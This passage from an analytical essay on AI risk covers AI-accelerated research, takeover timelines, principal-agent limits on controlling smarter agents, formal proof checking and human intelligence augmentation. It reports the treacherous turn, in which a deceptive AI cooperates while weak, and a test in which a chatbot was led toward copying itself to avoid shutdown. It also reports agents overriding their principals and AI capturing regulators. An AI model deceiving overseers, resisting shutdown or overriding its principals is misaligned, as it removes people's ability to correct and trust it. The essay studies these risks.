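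The published estimate also depends on the method. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Together these results make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research, but they do not establish that the pace has doubled across the industry.

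Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of a company's progress. In August Anthropic said that its models had not reached it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that the July models already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic had not observed a doubling from its current models, but had decided that one was close enough to act on.

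### What would keep an explosion going

The feedback loop that Good and Hawking described could start while people still do part of the research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez warns that each round would leave people less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. In the full version of this loop, called *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that no system could yet do this.

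A loop of this kind does not have to accelerate. Suppose that AI does all the research, that doubling its ability doubles the speed of research, and that each new doubling takes k times as much work as the last. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of k/2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, there are three possible outcomes:

| Work needed for each new doubling | Time taken by successive doublings | Result |
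|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the last | 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on | An explosion |
| 2 times the last | 12, 12, 12 months and so on | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times the last | 12, 18, 27 months and so on | A slowdown, although machines do all the work |

In the first case the formula fits an unlimited number of doublings into 48 months. A real process would stop when something else ran short, such as chips, electricity or useful experiments. In the model, an explosion requires each gain in speed to produce another, large enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. A company could therefore double its speed once and stay there without causing an explosion.

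The evidence on this point is thin. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. METR later found no major shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would halt progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But METR said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

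The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest general case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that hardware eventually reaches physical limits. In his best-known example, the number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling required about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

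The chip example weakens the explosion argument less than it seems to. Research effort per doubling rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling took only about 15% more effort than the last. In the simple model, that makes k about 1.15, which is below the limit of 2, so growth would still accelerate. An AI company could also add AI researchers by copying them, as far as its hardware allowed, instead of having to recruit and train people as chip makers did.

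Thorstad also challenges the model itself, noting that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. If so, doubling the resources behind an AI system may not double the speed of its research. The force of this objection depends on how performance is measured, because each fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by the same factor. No one has a comparable scale for research ability. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume an explosion, but he does not rule one out, and machines could still surpass humans through slower progress.

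### What the forecasts date

Forecasts for powerful AI differ by more than 20 years, partly because they describe different events. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, a system that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated an even chance that this would happen by about mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated an even chance by about mid-2030.

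METR's study of Anthropic led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying in November that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the acceleration to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam, who assessed the level AI had reached on everyday work rather than the pace of progress, found that the scenario overstated, by a factor of more than a hundred, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete.

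The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI's target, which is not a forecast, is to have an AI researcher capable of advancing the field by March 2028.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Their median date was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The survey counted a system as AGI only if it outperforms nine in ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, so an automated coder could arrive decades earlier without contradicting this forecast.

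None of these forecasts includes a date for the loss of control. Lifland comes closest in Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, which quotes him as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, though he gave no probability. According to Mother Jones, even among people who fear such outcomes, most expect extreme risks to be a few years away.

### The timing test

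A response with lead time L is in time if L < T + D, where T is the time until humans could lose control, D is any delay gained by slowing AI development, and all three run from the present. Nobody has a reliable estimate of T, so the forecast dates for AGI have to substitute for it. Those dates may be too early, if people keep control of AGI for years after it arrives, or too late, if a less capable system escapes control first.

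Take a response that depends on a child born in 2028 with greater mental ability, perhaps through genetic methods, who becomes a researcher at 25. That child starts work in 2053. Measured from late 2026, L is about 27 years, while the experts' AGI median gives a T of about 24. The response is late unless people can delay AI by more than three years. The earlier forecasts require far more:

| Forecast or target | Event | Date | Delay needed for a response in 2053 |
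|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | About 26 years |
| OpenAI's target | AI researcher | March 2028 | About 25 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | About 25 years |
| Lifland's median, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | About 23 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert median | AGI | 2050 | About 3 years |

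Even three years is much longer than any delay a leading company had announced by November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model "very substantial".

A response timed to the median date would not be safe, because the event is as likely to come before that date as after it. The example also assumes, optimistically, that one new researcher would be enough and that the work would succeed at once. A slowdown helps only if it delays AI more than it delays the response. AI cannot make a child grow up faster, though it may shorten L for software research.

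The choice of forecast matters most for responses that take a few years. A five-year response started in late 2026 would be ready in late 2031, about 18 years before the experts' median for AGI but more than a year after Lifland's April median for an automated coder.

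## Does a less intelligent party always lose control of a more intelligent one?

Even if machines quickly become far more capable than people, people lose control of them only if a less intelligent party cannot control a more intelligent one, which is the argument's fourth premise. This is not always true, since company owners hire lawyers and engineers who are cleverer than they are and can still dismiss them. Defenders of the premise mean only that control fails once the gap in ability grows wide enough.

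### The case for the premise

A more capable agent can predict what its controller will do, deceive the controller about its own plans and look further ahead. Humans have all these advantages over other animals. A hunter learns where deer drink, hides downwind and waits with a rifle, which the deer cannot guard against because they don't know what it is.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would similarly depend on a superintelligent machine. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system whose aims conflict with its makers' has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Its good behaviour during that time is therefore poor evidence of what it will do once it can resist.

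Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat a human, even without being able to predict its every move. In their view, people should take no comfort from being unable to say how a superintelligence would defeat them. They add that developers cannot be sure what aims an AI system ends up with, because they grow it through training rather than design it part by part.

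*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs another argument, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, from a podcast interview. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, and keep it bug-free for a century or more while it modified itself. Small risks do add up. If control has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. But this calculation assumes that the risk never falls and that nobody can recover from a failure.

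The comparisons with animals and chess leave out advantages other than intelligence. Gorillas did not build humans, train them or control their food supply. People with brains like ours existed for tens of thousands of years before they could decide whether gorillas survived, so tools and numbers mattered as well as intelligence. In chess, both sides start with equal forces, but a grandmaster with plenty of time can beat a top program that starts without its queen. A better starting position can make up for less ability, though a wider gap in ability requires a bigger advantage.

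The premise also divides people who agree on how powerful machines will become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and overpower every rival. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" think nobody will control it.

### A mother and her baby

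Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, knows of almost no case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He told a conference in August 2025 that the only model was "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people even after it surpassed them. According to Entrepreneur, he did not know how to do this technically.

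A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it cannot choose its food or correct her mistakes. Its influence comes from what she wants, which evolution shaped before the baby was born. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, influences rats in a similar way. It makes infected rats less afraid of cats, the animals in which it reproduces.

Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts would not keep people in control. TechCentral.ie, which criticises the comparison as sexist, quotes him as wanting AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". Like the domestication that Butler imagined, the arrangement would leave people unable to overrule the machines, and it would be hard to reverse if the instincts turned out slightly wrong.

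Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI". The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* explains that a system built to LeCun's design can act only to achieve the goals people give it, within built-in guardrails. These include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules such as not running people over. Subservience is the important difference between the two proposals, because a subservient system would let people overrule it, whereas a mother often wouldn't let her child overrule her.

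### Intelligence without the wish to dominate

LeCun rejects the idea that a more intelligent machine would try to take control. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved, whereas AI did not evolve. LeCun points out that political leaders often have staff cleverer than themselves, most of whom do not want the leader's job. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, notes that many science-fiction stories rely on machines with a humanlike drive to survive.

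Hinton answers that a machine can seek power without any such drive. Staying alive and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, so he expects a smart system to adopt both as subgoals. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it does not fear death.

Some of Hinton's evidence for this is weaker than he has made it sound. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a test that led him to say of AI systems, "They want to survive like we do." Researchers had instructed a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying it faced shutdown because the company no longer shared that goal, and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. Such a test can show that an assigned goal leads to self-preservation when the instructions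 all but suggest it, but not that the chatbot itself wished to survive.

Competition among AI systems might also select for the drive to dominate that evolution did not give them, even if no developer intended it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects that systems which happen to seek influence will tend to gain it, and may come to dominate unless people or rival systems suppress them. LeCun is right that intelligence does not entail a wish to dominate, but his design is safe only if developers get the goals and guardrails right.

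### What economists know about cleverer agents

Economists have studied a related problem for decades. A *principal* hires an *agent* to act on the principal's behalf, and the agent may have other interests. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this theory, along with the law of agency, to AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement. A homeowner and a builder illustrate the main ideas:

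- *Hidden information.* The builder knows whether the old pipes really need replacing, and the homeowner does not.
- *Hidden action.* The builder may fit cheap pipes behind the plaster, where the homeowner cannot see them.
- *Monitoring.* The homeowner can pay an inspector to look before the plaster goes on.
- *Incentives.* The homeowner can hold back the last payment until the pipes pass a test.

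These remedies rarely work perfectly. Economists call what the agent gains from the imperfections *agency rent*. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use *agency loss* for the gap between what the principal intended and what happens. They apply this term and principal-agent theory to an AI supervisor that assigns work to other AI agents, and note that hidden information does no harm when everyone's incentives match.

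A simple model shows where ability comes in. Suppose that cheating gains the builder g, that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and that a caught cheat pays a penalty F. A self-interested builder stays honest if:

p × F ≥ g

If a builder saves £1,000 by using cheap pipes and the penalty is £10,000, inspectors need to catch at least one cheat in ten to deter him. If he gets better at hiding the pipes and they catch only one in a hundred, the penalty has to rise to £100,000. A much more capable agent could hide its actions better, find more profitable ways to cheat and escape punishment. If it can escape every penalty, even perfect monitoring will not deter it. But the principal can hire other capable agents as inspectors, and an agent that wants the house to be sound gains nothing by cheating.

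In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used the economic literature on agency to argue that smarter agents need not be worse agents. He was replying to Christiano's scenario in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems that pursue easily measured goals. Hanson listed what makes agency harder, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can coordinate easily, but he did not include intelligence. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents and failures. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable ones.

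Stuart Armstrong replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* with examples of child kings deposed by their advisers. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector, Richard, took the throne from him, and he was probably murdered soon afterwards. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, was ten and had reigned for 36 days when his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists mostly study places where courts and rivals punish betrayal, and that Hanson's argument depends on such institutions being able to restrain AI. One commenter objected that a list of deposed children leaves out the children who kept their thrones. If advisers depose child rulers no more often than adult ones, the gap in wisdom may not be what matters, but neither side gave those rates.

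In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report that they searched the literature, asked specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows everything the agent could do, so they cannot test the fear that a superintelligence will do something its makers never thought of. Hanson objected that they had overstated his claim, which was only that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI will be radically different.

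Principal-agent theory identifies factors that affect control, but so far it can't predict what happens when the gap in intelligence is very wide. Carlier and Davidson expect agency rents to rise as monitoring gets harder and tasks get more complex, and to fall as easily copied AI systems compete with each other. Agents can also conflict with their principals without being more intelligent. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both primitive by current standards, overrode their principals' wishes in a simple shopping task.

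### Organisations as a test case

A large organisation can do things that none of its members could do alone, yet individuals partly control it. Shareholders dismiss directors, judges fine companies, and ministers direct departments whose work they could not do themselves. They seldom need to match the organisation's abilities, because they control its money, its legal permissions or the jobs of the people who run it.

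The Volkswagen case shows how this control can fail and recover. The company employed about 600,000 people in 2015, when it admitted to fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. It had deceived American regulators for about six years. A small team at West Virginia University helped to expose the deception by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The team was able to measure the emissions even though it could not have designed the engines or the software.

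The comparison between organisations and AI fails in several ways. An organisation's members do its thinking, at human speed, and any of them may refuse an order or talk to a journalist. Copies of one AI model may have the same aims, and none of them has a family, a conscience or a reputation outside the firm unless training has produced something equivalent. People developed the institutions that restrain companies over centuries, learning from many failures.

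Control of organisations is also less secure than it looks. Christiano, whom Hanson quotes, fears that corporations using powerful AI would pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while every measured result looked good. Organisations are therefore good evidence that people can control something moderately more capable than themselves when strong institutions surround it, but weak evidence about a superintelligence.

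### Why checking can be easier than producing

Volkswagen's critics succeeded because people can often check a result they couldn't produce. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do. This difference lets a weaker party use a stronger one without trusting it.

The clearest case is a *formal proof*, a mathematical argument written in steps so basic that a computer can check each of them. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even:

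1. If a and b are even, then a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, by the definition of "even".
2. Therefore a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the rules of arithmetic, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. Since m + n is a whole number, a + b is even, by the same definition.

A proof-checking program such as Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows from an accepted rule. The check requires no insight, and it works the same way on a million steps as on four. A person who trusts the program still has to read the definitions and the claim. If someone had defined "even" to mean "any whole number", Lean would accept a proof of a worthless theorem.

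This method had an unusual test in late 2026. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how a computer checked about a million lines of Lean code, while a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the formal claim with the original problem. The physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, though they also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof.

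They still had to think hard about the claim. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first test theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. Peter Woit of Columbia University was not persuaded by reports suggesting that the result solved half of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he argues that the prize rules exclude this weak form of existence. Lean cannot settle that dispute, which is about what the theorem means rather than whether its proof is valid.

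OpenAI had released far more mathematics on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts it published fell into 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of these results, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. By either count, most had no complete computer check. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

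Other results from these months also included both checked and unchecked claims. In early November, Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reported a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* covers a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow.

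| AI-written result | What a computer had checked | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 372 October results | Complete proofs for a third to 42% of them | The other proofs and, as of 10 October, whether the formal claims matched the original problems (Leech and colleagues) |
| Navier–Stokes | A proof in Lean | The accompanying paper, which does not match the Lean code, though the code probably does solve the problem (Hindustan Times) |
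| Yang–Mills existence | A proof in Lean | Whether the result meets the prize's definition of existence |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Four main theorems, with two independent versions of Lean | Whether the formal claim matches the conjecture, and an outside result on which one theorem relies (Infobae) |

In the best cases, people have to read very little. The model's 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has a formal claim of nine lines. The claim uses a definition from Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. At the other extreme, a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relied on two other new results that nobody had confirmed.

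Machine checking can also find errors in human work. The startup Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. The company reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, and independent experts told Quanta Magazine they were satisfied with its formalisations.

### Decisions that nobody can check this way

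A formal proof is easy to trust because mathematicians can state exactly what they want, which people can't do for most important decisions. Carlier and Davidson quote an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry, so a test of the seawater would show success, but the catalyst also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everyone slowly suffocates.

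Other results arrive too late to guide the decision. In Christiano's example, a voter, Bob, is deciding whether to support a candidate, Alice. A machine can learn by trial and error which messages persuade him, because each attempt produces a quick result, but it cannot learn this way whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. A president who receives AI advice to strike first in a military crisis cannot rerun the crisis to see whether waiting would have been better. A company deciding whether to release an AI system can test how it behaves now, but not how it would behave with more power, which is the concern in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

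People can check parts of such decisions by verifying the figures in a plan, trying a policy in one town or having rival AI systems criticise each other's advice in a debate. These checks are less conclusive than a formal proof, and a persuasive adviser can exploit whatever they leave unexamined.

### What else decides who is in control

The evidence supports the claim that a much more intelligent party is likely to escape control if its aims conflict with its controller's and nothing else holds it back. This is weaker than the claim that a less intelligent party always loses control. Whether anything holds the more intelligent party back depends on several other conditions.

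Resources can matter more than intelligence. The two bodyguards who killed Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 needed guns and access to her, not greater intelligence. People still own the chips and electricity that AI systems run on. But Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that AI systems could gain influence through ordinary agency rents, without any unusual failure, and later use it against people. People might grow richer throughout while their share of control shrinks.

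As Butler suggested, dependence on machines can leave people unable to use the power they hold. A hospital that has replaced staff with an AI system may control the off switch but be unable to use it, because no one is left to do the work. For now, machines also depend on people.

Greater numbers help whichever side can coordinate. Humans are far more intelligent than rats but have failed to rid most cities of them. Copies of one AI model may be able to coordinate easily. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun expects people to have their own AI assistants, which would block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. That would work only if the assistants kept acting in their users' interests.

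*What the stronger party wants* can make the other conditions almost irrelevant. A machine that accepts correction can stay under its users' control even if it is far more intelligent than they are. A machine that wants to resist can exploit any weakness in that control, and a wider gap in ability helps it find more weaknesses.

Who moves first affects all the rest. People have the first move today, because they train every system and decide what it can access. They could give that advantage away by letting AI run weapons, finances or AI research before they know how it will behave in those roles. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what current systems can do, and that both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

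## Could drugs, training or genetics raise human intelligence in time?

If a wide gap in ability makes machines hard to control, people could try to narrow it by raising their own intelligence. Drugs, training and genetics are the biological forms of this augmentation. Advocates of augmentation hope that more capable people could solve alignment, or govern AI well enough to manage without a solution. They seldom claim that people could match a superintelligence this way.

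In his last book, Hawking predicted that some people would defy laws against genetic engineering to improve their memory, health and lifespan, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*. He saw "no time to wait for Darwinian evolution". He also thought that unimproved humans would be unable to compete and would presumably die out or become unimportant, which is much the same fate he feared from machines.

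### Halt first, then augment

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the best-known strategy of this kind in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle, but that today's researchers cannot tell a real solution from an attractive mistake, much as alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Such people would also have ordinary human motives from the start, which nobody knows how to give a machine.

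The strategy depends on stopping AI development first. Yudkowsky and Soares write that augmentation could not save anyone from an AI breakthrough as early as 2028 or 2032. Even augmented researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment, so they could not outpace companies still building more powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares consider augmentation the most promising use of a halt, but they are very unsure it would succeed and want people to pursue other approaches as well.

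Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has developed the idea in more detail. According to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, before co-founding the Berkeley Genomics Project. He wants AGI development to stop. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the average.

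Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Seven standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only about 100 billion people have ever lived. No test can measure such an ability, because IQ compares people with one another. The target is therefore an extrapolation of the bell curve beyond anyone who could be tested to check it.

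### Drugs, training and education

Treatments for adults would be the fastest kind of augmentation, since nobody would have to wait for a child to grow up. Researchers have tested several thoroughly, with modest results.

Roberts, Jones, Sumnall and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of three stimulants in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* Modafinil improved performance on mental tests by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, by 0.21. Dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. If these gains carried over fully to IQ, they would add two or three points until the drug wore off. Methylphenidate helped most with recall and sustained attention, so it may mainly help people use the ability they already have.

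Stimulants can also make good thinkers perform worse. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 volunteers hard puzzles about which items to pack into a bag of limited capacity. On the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but chose their moves less well. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate. The study was small, but it is directly relevant to a plan to help the most able researchers.

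Cognitive training improves people's performance on the exercise they practise and on similar ones, but the improvement seldom carries over to other tasks. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016) combined 87 publications and found no convincing gain in reasoning among trainees compared with people who had spent the time on another activity. An earlier meta-analysis had found that one memory exercise raised IQ by three or four points, but much of that benefit came from trials whose comparison groups did nothing, so trainees may have done better because they expected to.

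Education has the strongest evidence for raising intelligence. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) analysed 42 datasets covering more than 600,000 people, concentrating on cases where schooling differed for reasons other than ability, such as a rise in the legal leaving age. Each extra year of schooling raised IQ by one to five points. It is unclear whether these gains keep accumulating or how far they reflect general ability. People who might solve alignment have usually had about twenty years of education already, so there is little room for more.

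Schools, cleaner water and iodised salt can still raise ability across a whole population. Benson-Tilsen strongly supports removing lead from the environment but doubts that it would do much to raise humanity's maximum level of intelligence. He dismisses brain training and supposed smart drugs as "weaksauce". The measurements mostly support his view and match what Algernon's law would predict for simple changes to an existing brain.

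### Choosing among embryos

Genetic methods are meant to raise intelligence before birth. Thousands of genetic variants affect it, each by a small fraction of an IQ point. A *polygenic score* adds up their estimated effects to predict a trait. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling.

Embryo selection uses the scores during in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

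1. A doctor collects several eggs from the mother and fertilises them in a laboratory.
2. After five or six days, the clinic removes a few cells from each embryo and usually freezes the embryos.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, and a company calculates a score for each embryo.
4. The parents choose which embryo the clinic will transfer to the womb.

This process does not alter any DNA. The child is one that the couple could have had anyway, and the expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly:

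expected gain = i(n) × 15 × √(r² / 2)

Here n is the number of usable embryos, and i(n) is the expected best of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. The term r² is the share of differences in IQ that the score predicts, and the formula halves it because the embryos are siblings. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* shows that scores within an IVF family centre on the parents' average and have about half the variance of scores in the whole population.

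With ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. If the score predicts 12% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.06, or about 5.7 IQ points. Other combinations give:

| Usable embryos | r² = 0.05 | r² = 0.12 | r² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.1 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points | 5.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 9.2 points | 18.8 points |

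Choosing from 100 embryos instead of 10 raises the expected gain by only about 60%. The table also shows why published estimates have differed so much. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) projected a gain of 11.5 points from the best of ten embryos. Its assumptions match the last column, in which a score predicts half of all differences in IQ, and no existing score comes close to that. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani and colleagues, 2019) used the scores of the time and put the gain at about 2.5 points. It also looked at 28 large families with grown children, and in only seven was the child with the highest score for height the tallest. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also concludes that selection has limited value for traits such as height and IQ.

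The formula is optimistic, because a score that works on unrelated adults may work less well on siblings. Parents who pass on variants linked to education also tend to provide more books and better schools, so the score partly reflects the effects of the home. Siblings share a home, so this part of the prediction disappears when parents choose among their own embryos. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test whether the sibling with the higher score does better. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* found that older scores predicted IQ and school achievement about 60% less strongly within families than between them. A loss that large would leave only two or three of the 5.7 points.

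Newer scores predict intelligence better. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* reports a score that predicts 16.4% of the variation in a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and checks it on 4,642 pairs of siblings. A follow-up, *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), used siblings from two studies. After correcting for the inaccuracy of short tests, it estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the score is associated with a rise of about 0.45 standard deviations in ability, even within families. At that rate, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 7 IQ points. The score is used in a commercial product, and its makers have not published the full method, although they report that a score built from public data supports the same conclusions.

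Some losses remain even with an accurate score. If the best embryo doesn't implant or the pregnancy fails, the parents have to use the next one. If each embryo has an even chance of becoming a baby, a gain of 5.7 points falls to about 4.1. Many couples also have far fewer than ten usable embryos. On the new score's figures, a couple could expect to gain about five points with ten embryos and about three with five. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people used to build them. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that 66% of the effect remained in African Americans.

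Selecting for one trait can change others, since the same genetic variants may affect both. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* adds that the link between a genetic score and a trait can shift as the environment changes, so data from today's adults may not reliably predict how today's embryos will turn out. The 2026 study found no substantial harmful side effects among the siblings it examined, and higher scores were associated with a lower risk of heart and metabolic disease.

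A gain of five IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one child, but if every child in a generation gained five points and scores still followed a bell curve, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 160. If only one couple in a hundred used selection, that number would rise by about 3%. The additional people would be no more intelligent than some already alive, and none would reach Benson-Tilsen's target.

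Laws in some countries limit how far embryo selection for intelligence could spread. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) lists Britain, Australia, France, Italy and Switzerland among the countries that in some form restrict embryo selection to avoiding disease. American companies already sell scores for intelligence. Live Science (2026) reports that scientists have not agreed how accurate a score must be before parents use it to choose an embryo, and that companies have little obligation to disclose the studies behind their services.

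### Iterated selection and gene editing

Larger gains would require combining variants that no single couple carries. Stephen Hsu argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that the variants already in the human population could produce ability far beyond anything yet seen. In a simple model, N variants affect intelligence equally, and each has a helpful and an unhelpful form that are equally common. The number of helpful forms a person carries is then like the number of heads in N coin tosses, with an average of N/2 and a standard deviation of √N/2. Someone with all the helpful forms would be √N standard deviations above average, which is 100 standard deviations if there are 10,000 variants.

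Nobody expects intelligence to keep rising that far in step with the number of variants. But Hsu argues that there is ample room above the best human minds so far, which he places roughly six standard deviations above average. He cites an experiment in which breeders have selected maize for oil content for more than 100 generations. The high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. The experiment shows how much variation can lie hidden in a population, but it is a poor guide to whether a brain would stay healthy after comparable changes.

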